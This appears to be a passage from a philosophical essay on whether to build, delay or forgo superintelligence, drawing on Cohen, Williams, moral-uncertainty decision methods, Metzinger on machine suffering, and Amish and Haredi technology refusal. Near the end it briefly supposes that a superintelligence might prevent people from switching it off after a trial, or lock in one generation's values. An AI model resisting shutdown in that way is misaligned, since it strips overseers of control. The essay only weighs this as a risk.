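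The example also assumes that people have to give up the old thing to get the new one. Cohen's reason doesn't apply when a gallery hangs a new painting on an empty wall. Nor would it apply to a superintelligence that designed a malaria vaccine and left schools, courts and friendships alone. In practice, though, a superintelligence would probably destroy something too. For example, a mathematician who had spent thirty years on a problem would lose the chance to solve it if a machine did so first. Cohen's view gives people a reason to count her loss even if the world gains a proof, but it doesn't follow that they should give up the vaccine.

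Bader also finds a problem with how people should judge a replacement after it happens. Suppose people wrongly accept the thing worth 120. Once it exists, they have an extra reason to keep it too, which we can again put at 30. Before the change, they stood to lose 130 and gain 120. Looking back, they have lost 130 and gained 150, so they should be glad of a change they had reason to refuse.

The order of events can matter too. If replacements worth 125 and 150 are both available, only the second justifies giving up the original. But people who mistakenly choose the first should then keep it, because 125 plus 30 is more than 150. Cohen's principle therefore gives human ways of life no lasting protection. If machines replaced them, even wrongly, anyone who later accepted the principle would have a reason to preserve the machines' civilisation.

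Bader suggests saying that existing things have a status people must respect, rather than giving them extra value. A large gain would then not automatically justify destroying them. This is a more promising way to explain why David is irreplaceable, but it would turn Cohen's view into a claim about duty. Someone can think it wrong to destroy David and still believe that a world with Eve would be more beautiful.

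### What else the value claim would need

To support the full value claim, an opponent of superintelligence would have to add something to Cohen's theory.

A conservative about existing value could give existing things absolute priority, so that no gain could make up for losing one. But this rule would forbid demolishing a handsome old house to build a children's hospital. It might also count against a ban on superintelligence, because people alive today are existing things of great value, and forgoing superintelligence would mean losing some of them to diseases it could have cured.

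Human goods and posthuman goods may also be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal either. Some people think this about a great novel and a great bridge. A human future would then be no worse than a posthuman one, but it would be no better either. Incomparability also doesn't cover the benefits people already understand, because parents can easily compare a healthy child with a dead one. The philosopher Nicholas Agar defends a related view, which *Enhancement and the conservative bias* (Davies, 2017) compares with Cohen's. Agar argues that radical enhancement would alienate people from what they now value, even if it gave them objectively better things. Davies doubts that people's outlook would change as severely as Agar predicts.

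She might instead hold that beyond a certain point more good adds nothing. She would then have to say that humanity has already reached that point, although many people still live in pain or die young. This premise also conflicts with Cohen's own. If more good adds nothing beyond that point, burning a Rembrandt would not make the world worse as long as enough great art remained.

Finally, she could deny that creating new beings has any value. That would remove the trillions of future people, and any happy machines, from Bostrom's calculation, but not the good that superintelligence could do for people who already exist, so the denial isn't enough by itself. It also makes it harder to explain why it would be bad if everyone decided not to have children, unless humanity itself is one of the things worth conserving.

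### Conserving people by changing them

Cohen regarded human enhancement as a threat to existing value, but Pugh and colleagues think his theory gives no sweeping objection to it. Their first argument draws on his belief that justice requires society to correct for bad luck. Nobody chooses to be born with little talent, so if justice always outweighs conservatism, Cohen may have had to favour enhancing the less talented. McPherson, in *Existential Conservatism*, also finds that Cohen's views about luck conflict with his appreciation of the given world, but thinks Cohen should have revised his views about luck.

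Changing a thing can also be a way of preserving it. Cohen's example was All Souls College in Oxford, which he wanted to preserve, but not exactly as it is. Pugh and colleagues observe that the college could install electricity without losing its identity, whereas a glass tower in the main quadrangle would spoil it. A drug that stopped someone's memory and hearing from fading would be more like repairing old stonework.

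By this reasoning, Cohen's principle seems to favour extending the lives of people who already exist over replacing them with new generations. That is the reverse of what Kass wanted, so opponents of superintelligence can't simply combine the two arguments. Cohen's principle even provides a conservative reason to build superintelligence, if nothing else could save the people now alive.

Pugh and colleagues call acceptable changes "organic", meaning that the thing keeps enough of its form and function to remain continuous with its past. Slowness doesn't guarantee this, since the glass tower would still spoil the quadrangle if it took fifty years to build. But some radical changes may be organic only if people make them slowly. Cohen's view might therefore support introducing powerful AI slowly, if people used the time to work out which institutions they wanted to keep.

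Danaher (2016), in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, uses Cohen's principle to argue for enhancement. Danaher assumes that people ought to keep their present values even if future ones might be superior. He then argues that automation threatens those values, and that drugs and implants could help people resist the threat. For example, a hospital might replace a surgeon with a more precise robot. Patients could benefit, but the surgeon would lose her life's work. The hospital could instead pay for drugs that steadied her hands and reduced her fatigue, which would improve results and keep her job worthwhile. A basic income would replace her salary but not her mastery or her contribution to other people's lives.

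This argument works well for robots that are somewhat better than surgeons, but matching superintelligence would take much more than steadier hands. The surgeon might have to replace so much of her brain that she would resemble the man in Cohen's ghastly scenario and lose what she was trying to conserve. In that case, Danaher's reasoning supports limiting the machines, at least in work that people value doing themselves.

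### Valuing from a human standpoint

In "The Human Prejudice" (2006), the philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humanity, but did not rest this on humans being important to the universe. He thought the universe has no point of view, so humans are neither important nor unimportant to it. On his view, people value things from a human standpoint because they have no other. If a stranger is drowning, the fact that she is human is reason enough to help, and nobody needs to add that she is rational or self-aware.

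Williams imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who decide, perhaps correctly, that the world would go better without humans. Someone who recognised only impartial reasons might have to help them. Williams thought people could reasonably resist, and that the real question was which side they were on. Cohen's principle gives anyone a reason to preserve a valuable existing thing, so in theory we could use it to persuade the aliens to spare humanity, whereas the loyalty to humanity that Williams defended gives a reason only to us.

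A racist could also ask people which side they are on. Williams replied that racists seldom treat race as a sufficient reason and usually add false claims, for instance that other groups are stupid. Many do, but a racist who dropped the false claims would still be wrong, so loyalty to one's own kind cannot always be a good reason. Williams needs loyalty to humanity to be a good reason, and he relies on how central that loyalty is to human life.

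Williams was also suspicious of attempts to perfect humanity, which he feared could turn into hatred of it. Pugh and colleagues answer that people can love someone and still want him to change. In their example, Charles's pathological envy is ruining his marriage to Charlotte, so he takes a drug to reduce it. Charlotte is being loyal to him if she encourages this, but would be disloyal if she left him for a less envious man. By the same distinction, a person on humanity's side could consistently want a superintelligence that helped people, but not one that replaced them.

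### Better artificial successors

In "If artificial superintelligence were to cause our extinction, would that be so bad?" (2025), the philosopher Émile Torres distinguished the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Torres concluded that nearly everyone, including most people who think humanity's disappearance would be good, would agree that killing everybody on Earth would be extremely bad. The serious disagreement is about whether humanity's absence would be bad in any way if nobody suffered or died early.

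Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, objects that Torres claimed to find a gap in the literature without properly reviewing it. He reports 259 Google Scholar results for "artificial superintelligence" together with "theoretical framework", and accepts that some may be irrelevant. This count doesn't show that anyone had filled the gap. Vilaça also suspects that superintelligence attracts attention because it makes a vivid story, and thinks people should divide their worry between possible causes of extinction according to the evidence. This is reasonable advice about how much to worry, but it doesn't help decide whether replacement would be bad.

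His complaint about the phrase "digital eugenics" is fairer. Torres had used it in connection with an earlier paper by Vilaça and Andrea Lavazza, which argued that if human extinction were imminent and unavoidable, creating silicon-based successors that carried some human value would be better than doing nothing. It didn't recommend replacing anyone. Cohen's principle gives no reason to object to this proposal, because the successors would not cause the loss. If they kept human music and languages in use, they would conserve part of what people had valued.

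The case is harder if humanity could continue, but people have fewer and fewer children and leave the Earth to conscious machines whose lives are better than theirs. No living person is destroyed, and Pugh and colleagues note that Cohen's argument may not extend to future people, who don't exist yet, unless humanity itself counts as an existing thing. Humanity plausibly does count. Similarly, All Souls has outlived many generations of its fellows, and its closure would be a loss even if the last fellows all retired happily.

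Cohen's conservatism gives him a reason for loyalty to humanity that Jonas lacked, one that doesn't depend on whether machines can have purposes or responsibilities. It also treats humanity's end as the loss of something that already exists, whereas Bostrom locates most of the loss in lives that would never begin. Someone could therefore regret a peaceful end to humanity without believing that anyone has a duty to fill the galaxy.

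But this reason is still finite. If humanity is worth 100 and the extra reason to keep it adds 30, people should let successors worth 150 replace it, though Cohen would expect them to mourn. Many people who find his view attractive would refuse even if the successors were worth 1,000, so a fixed amount of extra value can't explain their loyalty. They may think, with Williams, that humans needn't judge their own replacement impartially, or, with Bader, that humanity has a status that nobody may trade away. Either belief could justify the refusal, and people could hold either while accepting that the successors' world would be better.

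## Moral uncertainty as a reason to build and not to build

Someone can see merit in both Cohen's attachment to existing things and Bostrom's hopes for trillions of future lives, and not know which should prevail. This is moral uncertainty, and it would remain even if they knew exactly what superintelligence would do. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows what the nets would do, but not how much she owes to distant strangers.

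The humility that Sandel and Leo XIV recommend is the character trait of not overrating one's own powers or importance, which is different from moral uncertainty. A devout monk can be humble and have no moral doubts, while a conceited philosopher might be only 60% sure that utilitarianism is true. Humility usually favours restraint, but moral uncertainty can count against any confident choice, including a decision never to build superintelligence.

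MacAskill and colleagues think nearly everyone should be uncertain about ethics, because it is difficult, equally thoughtful people disagree about it, and people are generally overconfident. In research they cite, people who claimed to be 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time.

Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman, deny that moral uncertainty affects what people ought to do. On their view, people should do what is right, whatever they believe. *Moral Uncertainty* answers with the case of Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and a vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animals probably don't matter morally, but she isn't sure. If she orders the foie gras, she gains nothing and risks doing wrong, so her doubt seems to give her a reason to order the risotto.

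### Three ways to choose

Suppose a legislator's credence, or degree of belief, is 0.7 in a bioconservative view and 0.3 in a growth view, on which the future is better the more good lives and knowledge it contains. She can support building superintelligence soon, waiting and perhaps building it later, or never building it. The invented scores below represent how strong the reasons for each option would be if a given view were true, which MacAskill and colleagues call the option's choiceworthiness.

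| | Building soon | Waiting | Forgoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioconservative view (0.7) | −10 | −8 | 0 |
| Growth view (0.3) | 50 | 90 | 0 |
| Expected score | 8 | 21.4 | 0 |
| Expected score, equal ranges | −5.3 | −2.6 | 0 |
| Expected score, equal variances | −1.2 | −0.6 | 0 |

On the bioconservative view, waiting is almost as bad as building soon because it will probably end in building. On the growth view, waiting is best because it makes success more likely. Waiting is therefore better than building soon on both views, so the legislator has to decide between waiting and forgoing superintelligence.

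The simplest method is to act on the view she finds most likely, which means forgoing superintelligence. But the result depends on how she counts views. If her bioconservatism is a mixture of Kass's view (0.25), Sandel's (0.25) and Cohen's (0.2), the growth view becomes the most likely one, and she should wait. It would be strange for her decision to change just because she noticed that Kass and Sandel disagree.

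She could avoid this problem by choosing the option most likely to be right, which is still forgoing, with a probability of 0.7, but she would then ignore how much is at stake. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, a doctor is unsure whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters. One treatment is fine if the chimpanzee's welfare doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, another is the reverse, and a third is slightly wrong either way. The third seems the sensible choice, even though it has no chance of being the best.

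MacAskill and colleagues therefore recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness when people can compare the stakes across different views. For each option, the legislator multiplies its score on each view by her credence in that view and adds the results. Waiting scores 0.7 × −8 + 0.3 × 90 = 21.4, compared with 8 for building soon and 0 for forgoing, so she should wait.

Bostrom (2009) suggested another method, which is to imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote, which avoids multiplying scores from different views. He offered this only as a metaphor, and the results depend heavily on the rules. If 70 of 100 delegates were bioconservative and a simple majority decided, they would outvote the other 30 every time and have no reason to bargain. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry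 and Ord (2021) prefer a rule under which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

That rule makes compromise attractive. Suppose someone proposes a strict pause, under which building superintelligence stays illegal unless two successive generations vote to allow it. This option scores −2 on the bioconservative view and 60 on the growth view. Without a deal, there is a 70% chance of forgoing superintelligence and a 30% chance of ordinary waiting. The expected score is then −2.4 for the bioconservative delegates and 27 for the growth delegates. Both groups do better by agreeing to the strict pause, and each can see this without comparing its scores with the other's.

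Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace voting with a standard solution from bargaining theory. In the published version, they leave open whether this is better than a suitable form of maximising expected choiceworthiness. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, discusses a version that gives each theory a share of a person's resources in proportion to her credence in it. This suits a charity donor better than a legislator, because the choice of whether to build superintelligence can't be divided in proportion to credence, but a government could divide its research budget this way.

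### How to compare the stakes

The expected scores assume that a point on one view matters as much as a point on the other. Ted Lockhart, an American philosopher, proposed treating the gap between the best and worst options as the same size on every view. The growth view's scores run from 0 to 90 and the bioconservative view's from −10 to 0, so the legislator would divide the growth scores by nine. Forgoing then has the highest expected score, at 0, compared with about −2.6 for waiting and −5.3 for building soon.

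Her credences and each view's ranking of the options are unchanged. Waiting is better if a growth point is worth more than about a fifth of a bioconservative point, and forgoing is better if it is worth less. So two people could agree about how likely each view is and still disagree about whether to wait or to forgo superintelligence.

MacAskill and colleagues show how hard it can be to set an exchange rate between moral views. Suppose that on one view killing is 1,000 times as bad as letting someone die, and on another the two are equally bad. The second view could mean that letting someone die is as serious as killing is on the first, or that killing is as minor as letting someone die is on the first. Someone who gave some credence to the former interpretation would have to worry far more about the deaths she could prevent by donating money.

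For superintelligence, the stakes of two moral views are easier to compare when both views concern how good the future would be. A bioconservative and an advocate of growth can agree about how bad it is for a child to die of malaria and measure other things against that. If they do, the stakes will probably be much larger on the growth view, because on that view many more lives depend on the decision. A claim about duty is harder to compare. If building superintelligence is wrong because nobody may impose a ruler on later generations, it isn't clear how many children's deaths would be equally serious.

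Rescaling is more reasonable where no comparison is available, but MacAskill and colleagues reject Lockhart's version. Suppose a murderer at the door asks a woman where her family is. She is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value, and 1% sure that lying is absolutely wrong. On Lockhart's method she shouldn't lie, because one lie would count for as much as the worst outcome the utilitarian view recognises. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, a measure of how widely all of a view's scores are spread, so that a view gains no extra influence by putting every act at one of two extremes. In the legislator's case, forgoing ranks highest under either method.

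They also rescale across all the choices a person might face, but the table covers only one. On the growth view, the decision about superintelligence might matter far more than nearly any other. If she equalises the stakes within this decision alone, she removes that extra importance before considering whether it is real.

### Reasons not to build

Building superintelligence might be irreversible, so waiting has option value, the benefit of keeping choices available in case one turns out to be better. If the legislator could learn which view was true before deciding, she would forgo superintelligence if it was the bioconservative view and wait if it was the growth view. Deciding with that knowledge is worth 0.3 × 90 = 27 on the original scale, 5.6 more than choosing now.

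A superintelligence might also make one set of values permanent. MacAskill and colleagues note that mistaken moral views helped sustain slavery and the subjection of women, and that it would be surprising if the present generation were the first whose moral views were even broadly correct. If plantation owners had built a superintelligence in 1780 that enforced their values, abolition might never have come, and a guarantee that the machine would do exactly what they intended would have made that outcome more likely.

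The machine itself might have moral claims. In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Metzinger (2021) called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He argued that nobody should risk a large increase in suffering without very good reasons. Scientists have no good theory of consciousness, and no theory of suffering that would apply to computers as well as animals, so they can't yet calculate the risk. Conscious machines might come to far outnumber humans. Metzinger compared this to evolution, which filled the world with suffering animals long before there were people.

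Metzinger's proposal would not ban superintelligence, because he thinks intelligence and consciousness need not go together. A brilliant machine might feel nothing, and a fairly stupid one might suffer intensely. He also listed conditions that any suffering creature must meet, such as having a conscious model of itself, and argued that engineers could prevent suffering by blocking any one of them. But he warned that companies might profit from machines that suffer, if inescapable discomfort made the machines learn faster. The research needed to prevent artificial suffering might also produce the first case of it.

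*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) replies that Metzinger's argument is unsound as it stands and rests on a category error. If the error is to treat machines as capable of suffering, the critic needs a theory of consciousness that rules out machine suffering, and Metzinger bases his case for a ban on the lack of such a theory.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the uncertainty. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. They concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with these features. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argued that some AI systems had a realistic chance of being conscious in the near future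 and urged companies to prepare.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel described a dilemma about machines that may or may not be persons. If people give them full rights, a rescue team might leave five humans in a fire to save six machines that feel nothing. If people refuse them rights and the machines are persons, switching one off could be murder. He recommended that developers avoid making machines whose moral status is in doubt. This is good advice for a chatbot, but following it might rule out superintelligence for a long time, since people would probably disagree about whether any machine that could reason about its own interests was a person.

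If machines could suffer, they could perhaps also be happy, and on the growth view billions of happy machines would be a reason to build. Metzinger avoided this conclusion by treating it as more important to prevent suffering than to promote happiness. Many people share that priority, but it is contested. The risk that machines would suffer is therefore a stronger reason to wait until people understand consciousness than to never create conscious machines.

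### Reasons not to forgo superintelligence for ever

A ban that later generations couldn't lift would also close options and impose one generation's values on the rest. Metzinger's proposal is more modest, since he allowed for lifting his ban before 2050 or extending it afterwards, depending on what people had learned.

Superintelligence might also help people find out what is right. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered instructing a machine to do whatever is morally right and relying on its greater intelligence to discover what that is. If there are moral truths that humans are too biased or limited to see, giving up superintelligence for ever could mean never learning them.

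The value of such help depends on how reliable it would be. *Moral Uncertainty* describes the head of a foundation who has $10 million to give either to malaria prevention or to a campaign to free hens from cages. She thinks there is a 1% chance that the hens matter enough to make the campaign much better. Learning the truth for certain would be worth up to $3.7 million to her. If the philosophical arguments she consulted were right only 75% of the time, they would be worth about $300,000. At 70%, they would be worth nothing, because they could never change her decision.

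By the same reasoning, advice could move the legislator from waiting to forgoing on the original scale only if it was right at least 83% of the time. It would be very hard to tell whether a machine was that reliable. A mathematician can check a machine's proof line by line, but there is no agreed list of correct moral answers to check its moral advice against. People who trusted only the machines that agreed with them would learn little.

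People also couldn't ask a superintelligence whether to build it, because they would have to build it first. Less capable systems could point out inconsistencies and find forgotten arguments while people made up their own minds. The hope of moral discovery is therefore a reason to keep the option of building superintelligence, but a poor reason to build it soon.

### When enormous stakes swamp everything else

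If the legislator included all of Bostrom's future lives, the growth view's score for waiting might be 90 trillion instead of 90. Even if she gave that view a one-in-a-million chance of being true, it would contribute 90 million points, and her bioconservative objections would make no difference. Hardly anyone thinks a person should stake the future on a theory she considers almost certainly false.

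But large stakes don't always favour building. On a view that prioritises preventing suffering, trillions of miserable machines would be a catastrophe of similar size. If building superintelligence is absolutely forbidden, its score might be minus infinity. The legislator should also give some tiny credence to the opposite view, on which forgoing it is infinitely wrong. With infinite scores on both sides, the expected value is undefined and the method gives no answer.

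MacAskill and colleagues don't think the legislator can avoid the problem by giving such views zero credence, since she can imagine evidence that would change her mind, such as all her most thoughtful colleagues accepting one of them. Their main reply is that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, because an infinitely good heaven might exist, and that nobody has found a wholly satisfactory solution. This shows that the problem isn't unique to moral uncertainty, but it doesn't settle what the legislator should do.

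They also suggest that an absolute prohibition may only rank options, without implying how much worse one is than another. For views like that, they recommend the Borda rule, which some elections use. If the legislator treats both her views this way, each option gets a point for every option it beats under each view, weighted by her credence in that view. Forgoing then scores 1.4, waiting 1.3 and building soon 0.3. The size of the stakes no longer affects the result, but waiting would win if her credence in the bioconservative view fell only from 0.7 to 0.65.

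Methods that stop high-stakes moral views from swamping the others may also discard something important, because some decisions matter far more than others. A reasonable compromise is to let larger stakes count when a decision-maker has fair confidence in the view and can compare it with others, and to distrust any conclusion that depends on a one-in-a-million credence. This compromise is imprecise, but philosophers have not yet found a precise rule that works.

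### The long reflection and the case for waiting

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argued that humanity should first make itself safe from existential catastrophe and then begin a "long reflection" on what kind of future would be best. Ordinary life would continue, and people wouldn't have to answer every moral question. They would need only enough confidence in their general direction before taking irreversible steps, which would include building superintelligence.

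The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that a long reflection would require a world government strong enough to stop anyone from acting before it ended. Such a government might never give up its power. The objection is serious for Ord's full proposal, which could delay many kinds of irreversible change, but weaker for a pause that covers only superintelligence. Reflection also might not produce agreement, since philosophers have argued about utilitarianism for more than two centuries. Jonas would probably add that people shouldn't treat their lives merely as preparation for a better future, though they can discuss superintelligence without doing so.

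In the legislator's case, humility in the sense of moral uncertainty rules out building soon, because waiting is better on both views. This depends partly on superintelligence being dangerous. If it were certain to be safe, building soon might score 100 on the growth view and waiting 95, since delay would no longer make success more likely. The expected scores would then be 23 and 22.9, almost a tie, before she considered what she might learn about morality while waiting. Even if safety weren't guaranteed, building soon could be better on a growth view that counted only people now alive, for the reasons Bostrom gave in 2026.

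The strict pause makes the choice between waiting and forgoing depend less on the scale. Its expected score is 16.6 on the original scale and 0.6 with equal ranges, both higher than forgoing's. Forgoing still wins if she acts only on the most likely view and, very narrowly, if she counts only rankings. It would also win with equal ranges if bioconservatives expected companies to weaken the pause until building became inevitable, and scored it below about −2.9.

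Humility therefore supports waiting, under rules that make building superintelligence difficult but not impossible. Someone nearly certain of an absolute duty not to build it would have reason to forgo it permanently, but such certainty is hard to justify when thoughtful people disagree so much. For the next few decades, that person and a supporter of the strict pause could vote for almost the same laws. They would differ over whether to let later generations reopen the question, and perhaps over whether to fund research into machine consciousness that might one day give those generations a reason to build.

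## Communities that give up technologies by choice

Under a strict pause, several generations would live without a superintelligence they might have built. Some communities already refuse technologies that their neighbours use every day, and opponents of superintelligence can cite them as evidence that people lose little by refusing. The best known are the Old Order Amish, a Christian group in North America whose churches go back to the Anabaptists of sixteenth-century Europe.

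### How the Amish decide

The Amish have no central authority. Each church district, a congregation of 20 to 40 households, keeps its own rules, called the Ordnung (German for "order"), on matters such as clothing, leisure and technology. Members usually pass the rules on by word of mouth, according to the Young Center at Elizabethtown College, which studies the Amish. Old Order Amish may not own cars, televisions or personal computers, take electricity from public lines, or attend high school.

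The historian Steven Nolt describes the procedure in *You hold the whole world in your hand* (2015). Members review the Ordnung twice a year, before communion, and every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. A bishop can't decide for them, but he can delay a change by keeping it off the agenda. The burden of proof is on whoever wants the change. But members often try a new device before their district has a rule about it. The district may gradually accept the device or, months or even years later, ask the owners to give it up.

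The Amish judge a device mainly by what it does to the community. An Amish publication says that the car is hardly wrong in itself, but that its free use would send family members off in all directions. The Amish object to mains electricity because a house with a socket in every room is ready for any appliance. They prefer to decide first whether they want a refrigerator and, if they do, to run it on propane.

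The Amish also distinguish between owning a thing and using it. A man who isn't allowed to own a car can hire a driver, and a shopkeeper can rent a building with electric lights that she wouldn't install at home. Nolt argues that this is consistent rather than hypocritical, because the aim is to keep people dependent on each other. Someone who has to arrange a lift travels less and relies more on other people.

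These objections would apply even if the technology were safe in the ordinary sense. The Amish, for example, would still object to a car guaranteed never to crash, because it would scatter families just as widely.

### The telephone

In the early 1900s, some Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had telephones. Gossip on the lines caused a series of quarrels, and in 1910 the households jointly disconnected their telephones. The church decided that calls lacked the gestures, clothes and silences that help people understand each other face to face. The Old Order Mennonites, a related group, had faced the same problem a few years earlier. *Shunning The Telephone*, in Invention & Technology, recounts that a deacon begged his bishop to avoid a split, and that the bishop's 1907 ruling banned telephones for clergy but allowed them for other members. Mennonites in Ohio and Indiana did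 split.

The Amish still needed to call doctors and customers, so groups of families put up shared telephone booths at the ends of farm lanes. Business owners later moved telephones closer to their workshops. Some still advertise a best time to call, such as 6:30 to 7:00 a.m., when the owner stands beside an outdoor telephone.

Amish builders began using mobile phones in the early 1990s, on sites that had no landlines yet. Many districts might have accepted the phones if they had only made calls, but after 2007 the phones also brought the internet into the house. In 2014 an Amish businessman told young people in Lancaster that nobody consistently makes good choices alone. He thought a private screen was dangerous because it hid people's choices from everyone who could help.

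In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems describes the "black-box phone", one settlement's solution for the about 100 building crews that left every day and needed to make calls. It connects an ordinary landline telephone to the mobile network and draws power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It can't send messages or reach the internet, it is awkward to carry, and the whole crew can hear each conversation.

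Practice is looser than the rules. Ems repeatedly met people who owned mobile phones although their church forbade it, and one minister had a Facebook account. Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish* describes an unspoken deal in which ministers preach against phones and computers but seldom stop business owners from using them. Amish America's *Do Amish use telephones?* reports that leaders find it hard to oppose a device once most members have it. But some districts were still reaffirming the ban on telephones inside the house more than a century after 1910.

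### Computers and AI

The Amish have treated computers in much the same way. In 2005 a Mennonite named Allen Hoover built the Classic Word Processor, which handles documents, spreadsheets and invoices but has no internet connection, sound or games. A furniture maker whom Ems met receives his customers' emails by fax.

AI is too new for most Amish districts to have settled rules on it. Erik German visited Holmes County, Ohio, for New York magazine, and the opening of his report appears in QOSHE's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026). One congregation there bans smartphones and social media but allows flip phones and filtered internet access. Its minister, Daniel Wengerd, used a chatbot to write his wife a Valentine, and she noticed. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* quotes a 21-year-old who called ChatGPT's telephone number from his flip phone to ask about an excavating machine.

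Amish people who have tried generative AI are a small minority. A local historian told German that fewer than half of the county's Amish are online, and that under 10% of those have tried generative AI. In a settlement of about 40,000, that is fewer than 2,000 people. Most of them use it only for work. A young salesman quoted in Futurism's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* was glad that he couldn't lie in bed asking it questions.

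### Filtered phones among Haredi Jews

Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) Jews have tried something similar on a larger scale. In 2012 some 40,000 men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear rabbis condemn the internet. According to a scholar quoted in Keene's *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*, the original goal was a total ban, but the leaders soon settled for filtering.

Haredi rabbis in Israel also banned the internet at first, then let particular people use it to earn a living, according to *Haredi Society and the Internet*, a 2022 analysis from the Israeli research institute INSS. A rabbinical committee worked with phone companies to produce "kosher" phones, which block text messages, video and the internet. Their numbers begin with special digits, so other people can tell who has one. In 2020, 61% of Haredim in Israel used the internet in some form, but 70% had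 no mobile phone with internet access and 85% avoided social networks.

AI has weakened this system because people can speak to it on a phone with no screen. The leader of the Satmar Hasidim complained, in Israel National News' *Satmar Rebbe warns*, that keeping dangerous devices out of the home no longer works. In February 2026 the rabbis of another Hasidic group, Gur, forbade any dialogue with AI, even for work. Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* reports that they still allow supervised tools that work without open-ended conversation, such as image generators. In their letter, the rabbis write that many people have found a convenient "friend" in a thing that isn't alive.

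Some of the rabbis' reasons would apply even if the machine gave good answers. A Haredi leader told Keene that if he could get a commentary on scripture by pressing a button, that would be a problem, because the effort is part of what makes study holy. A superintelligence that wrote flawless commentaries would make the problem worse. Kass made a similar point about unearned improvement, but Haredim have organised their lives around the idea, and many men study far into adulthood.

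### Whether Japan gave up the gun

Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) describes what seems a better precedent, because it concerns a whole country. Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543. Within a few decades, Japanese smiths were making them in great numbers, and warlords were using them to win major battles. After the Tokugawa shoguns took power in 1603, the government limited who could make guns, and production fell. Perrin argued that Japan returned to the sword for more than two centuries, partly because samurai despised a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman from a distance. He hoped the story would encourage people who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons.

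Historians have corrected much of this. The shoguns and regional lords kept their arsenals, and gunnery schools kept teaching. In "The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan" (2009), David Howell showed that guns were common in farming villages, where people used them against boar and deer. Japan neglected guns more than it gave them up, because it had largely stopped fighting wars and had little reason to improve them.

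Guns stagnated in Japan because one government controlled the country and had no serious rival nearby. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rushed to acquire modern weapons. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would also need effective control everywhere, but there would be no foreign power outside the ban to threaten it.

### Where the precedents fall short

The Amish show that a community can resist a useful technology for a long time. They also don't treat their decisions as final, since a district can change its mind at the next review. *The Amish approach to AI* (Berkman Klein Center, 2024) quotes the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, who wants an "Amish-inspired conversation" about whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

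But the Amish method relies heavily on trying technologies out. The families of Lancaster County could disconnect their telephones in 1910, but a superintelligence might be able to prevent people from switching it off after a trial. A society that wanted to follow the Amish would then have to judge the machine without trying it first.

These communities also depend on people who make different choices. An Amish mother can take a baby with pneumonia to a hospital, but an entirely Amish world couldn't staff one because nobody would have gone to medical school. The Amish are exempt from military service, according to EBSCO's *Amish Culture*, so other people defend them. JNS reports that hundreds of thousands of Israeli Haredim with basic phones don't receive the army's early warnings of incoming missiles, and that rabbis have asked the army for alternatives.

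If everyone gave up superintelligence, there would be no outsiders to develop what they went without. The world would still have medical schools and armies, but the Amish example can't show how much else it would lack, because the Amish have always been able to use their neighbours' medicine.

A ban on superintelligence would also be harder to enforce than a church district's rules. A district has about 130 members, including children, and they see each other constantly. Its rule against mobile phones can survive even if a third of them break it, but a single laboratory could cause a ban on superintelligence to fail. Weapons treaties and scientists' moratoria apply more widely than a district's rules, but most of them can also survive some cheating.

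A worldwide ban on superintelligence would be easier to keep than Amish limits on technology in one respect, because no company would go out of business for lack of something its competitors didn't have either. Much of the pressure on the Amish comes from competitors. An Amish metalworker with about 30 employees told German that he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail.

The most important difference is consent. Amish adults choose baptism, and people who dislike the rules can leave, though some face severe consequences. A district that gives up the telephone doesn't stop the next town from using it. Nobody could leave a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and it would bind even people who think the technology could save their children.

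### Contentment and adaptive preferences

The Amish population is growing quickly. The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates it at 421,200 in June 2026, about 10,245 more than a year earlier and 32% more than in 2017. The centre says the population doubles about every 20 years, although at the past year's growth rate of 2.5%, doubling would take 28 years. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of the children join the church as young adults.

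These figures show that the way of life can sustain itself, but they don't measure how happy anyone is. Large families would produce growth even if many parents were miserable. The share who join is better evidence, since joining is a choice. But a 20-year-old who refuses may lose her community, and she has no high-school education to help her find work elsewhere. Members who later leave can face shunning, which Ems calls potentially devastating.

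Direct evidence on life satisfaction in these communities is scarce and mixed. "Beyond Money" (2004), by the psychologists Ed Diener and Martin Seligman, collects life-satisfaction scores on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. Amish people in Pennsylvania averaged 5.8, the same as a sample of the richest Americans, while a group of Amish in Illinois averaged 4.9.

Even high scores might mislead, because people often stop wanting what they can't have. The philosopher Jon Elster called the resulting preferences "adaptive" in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The book's title refers to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach must be sour. Elster distinguished this unconscious adjustment from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a monk might. A useful check is whether people keep the preference when they know about the alternative and could have it.

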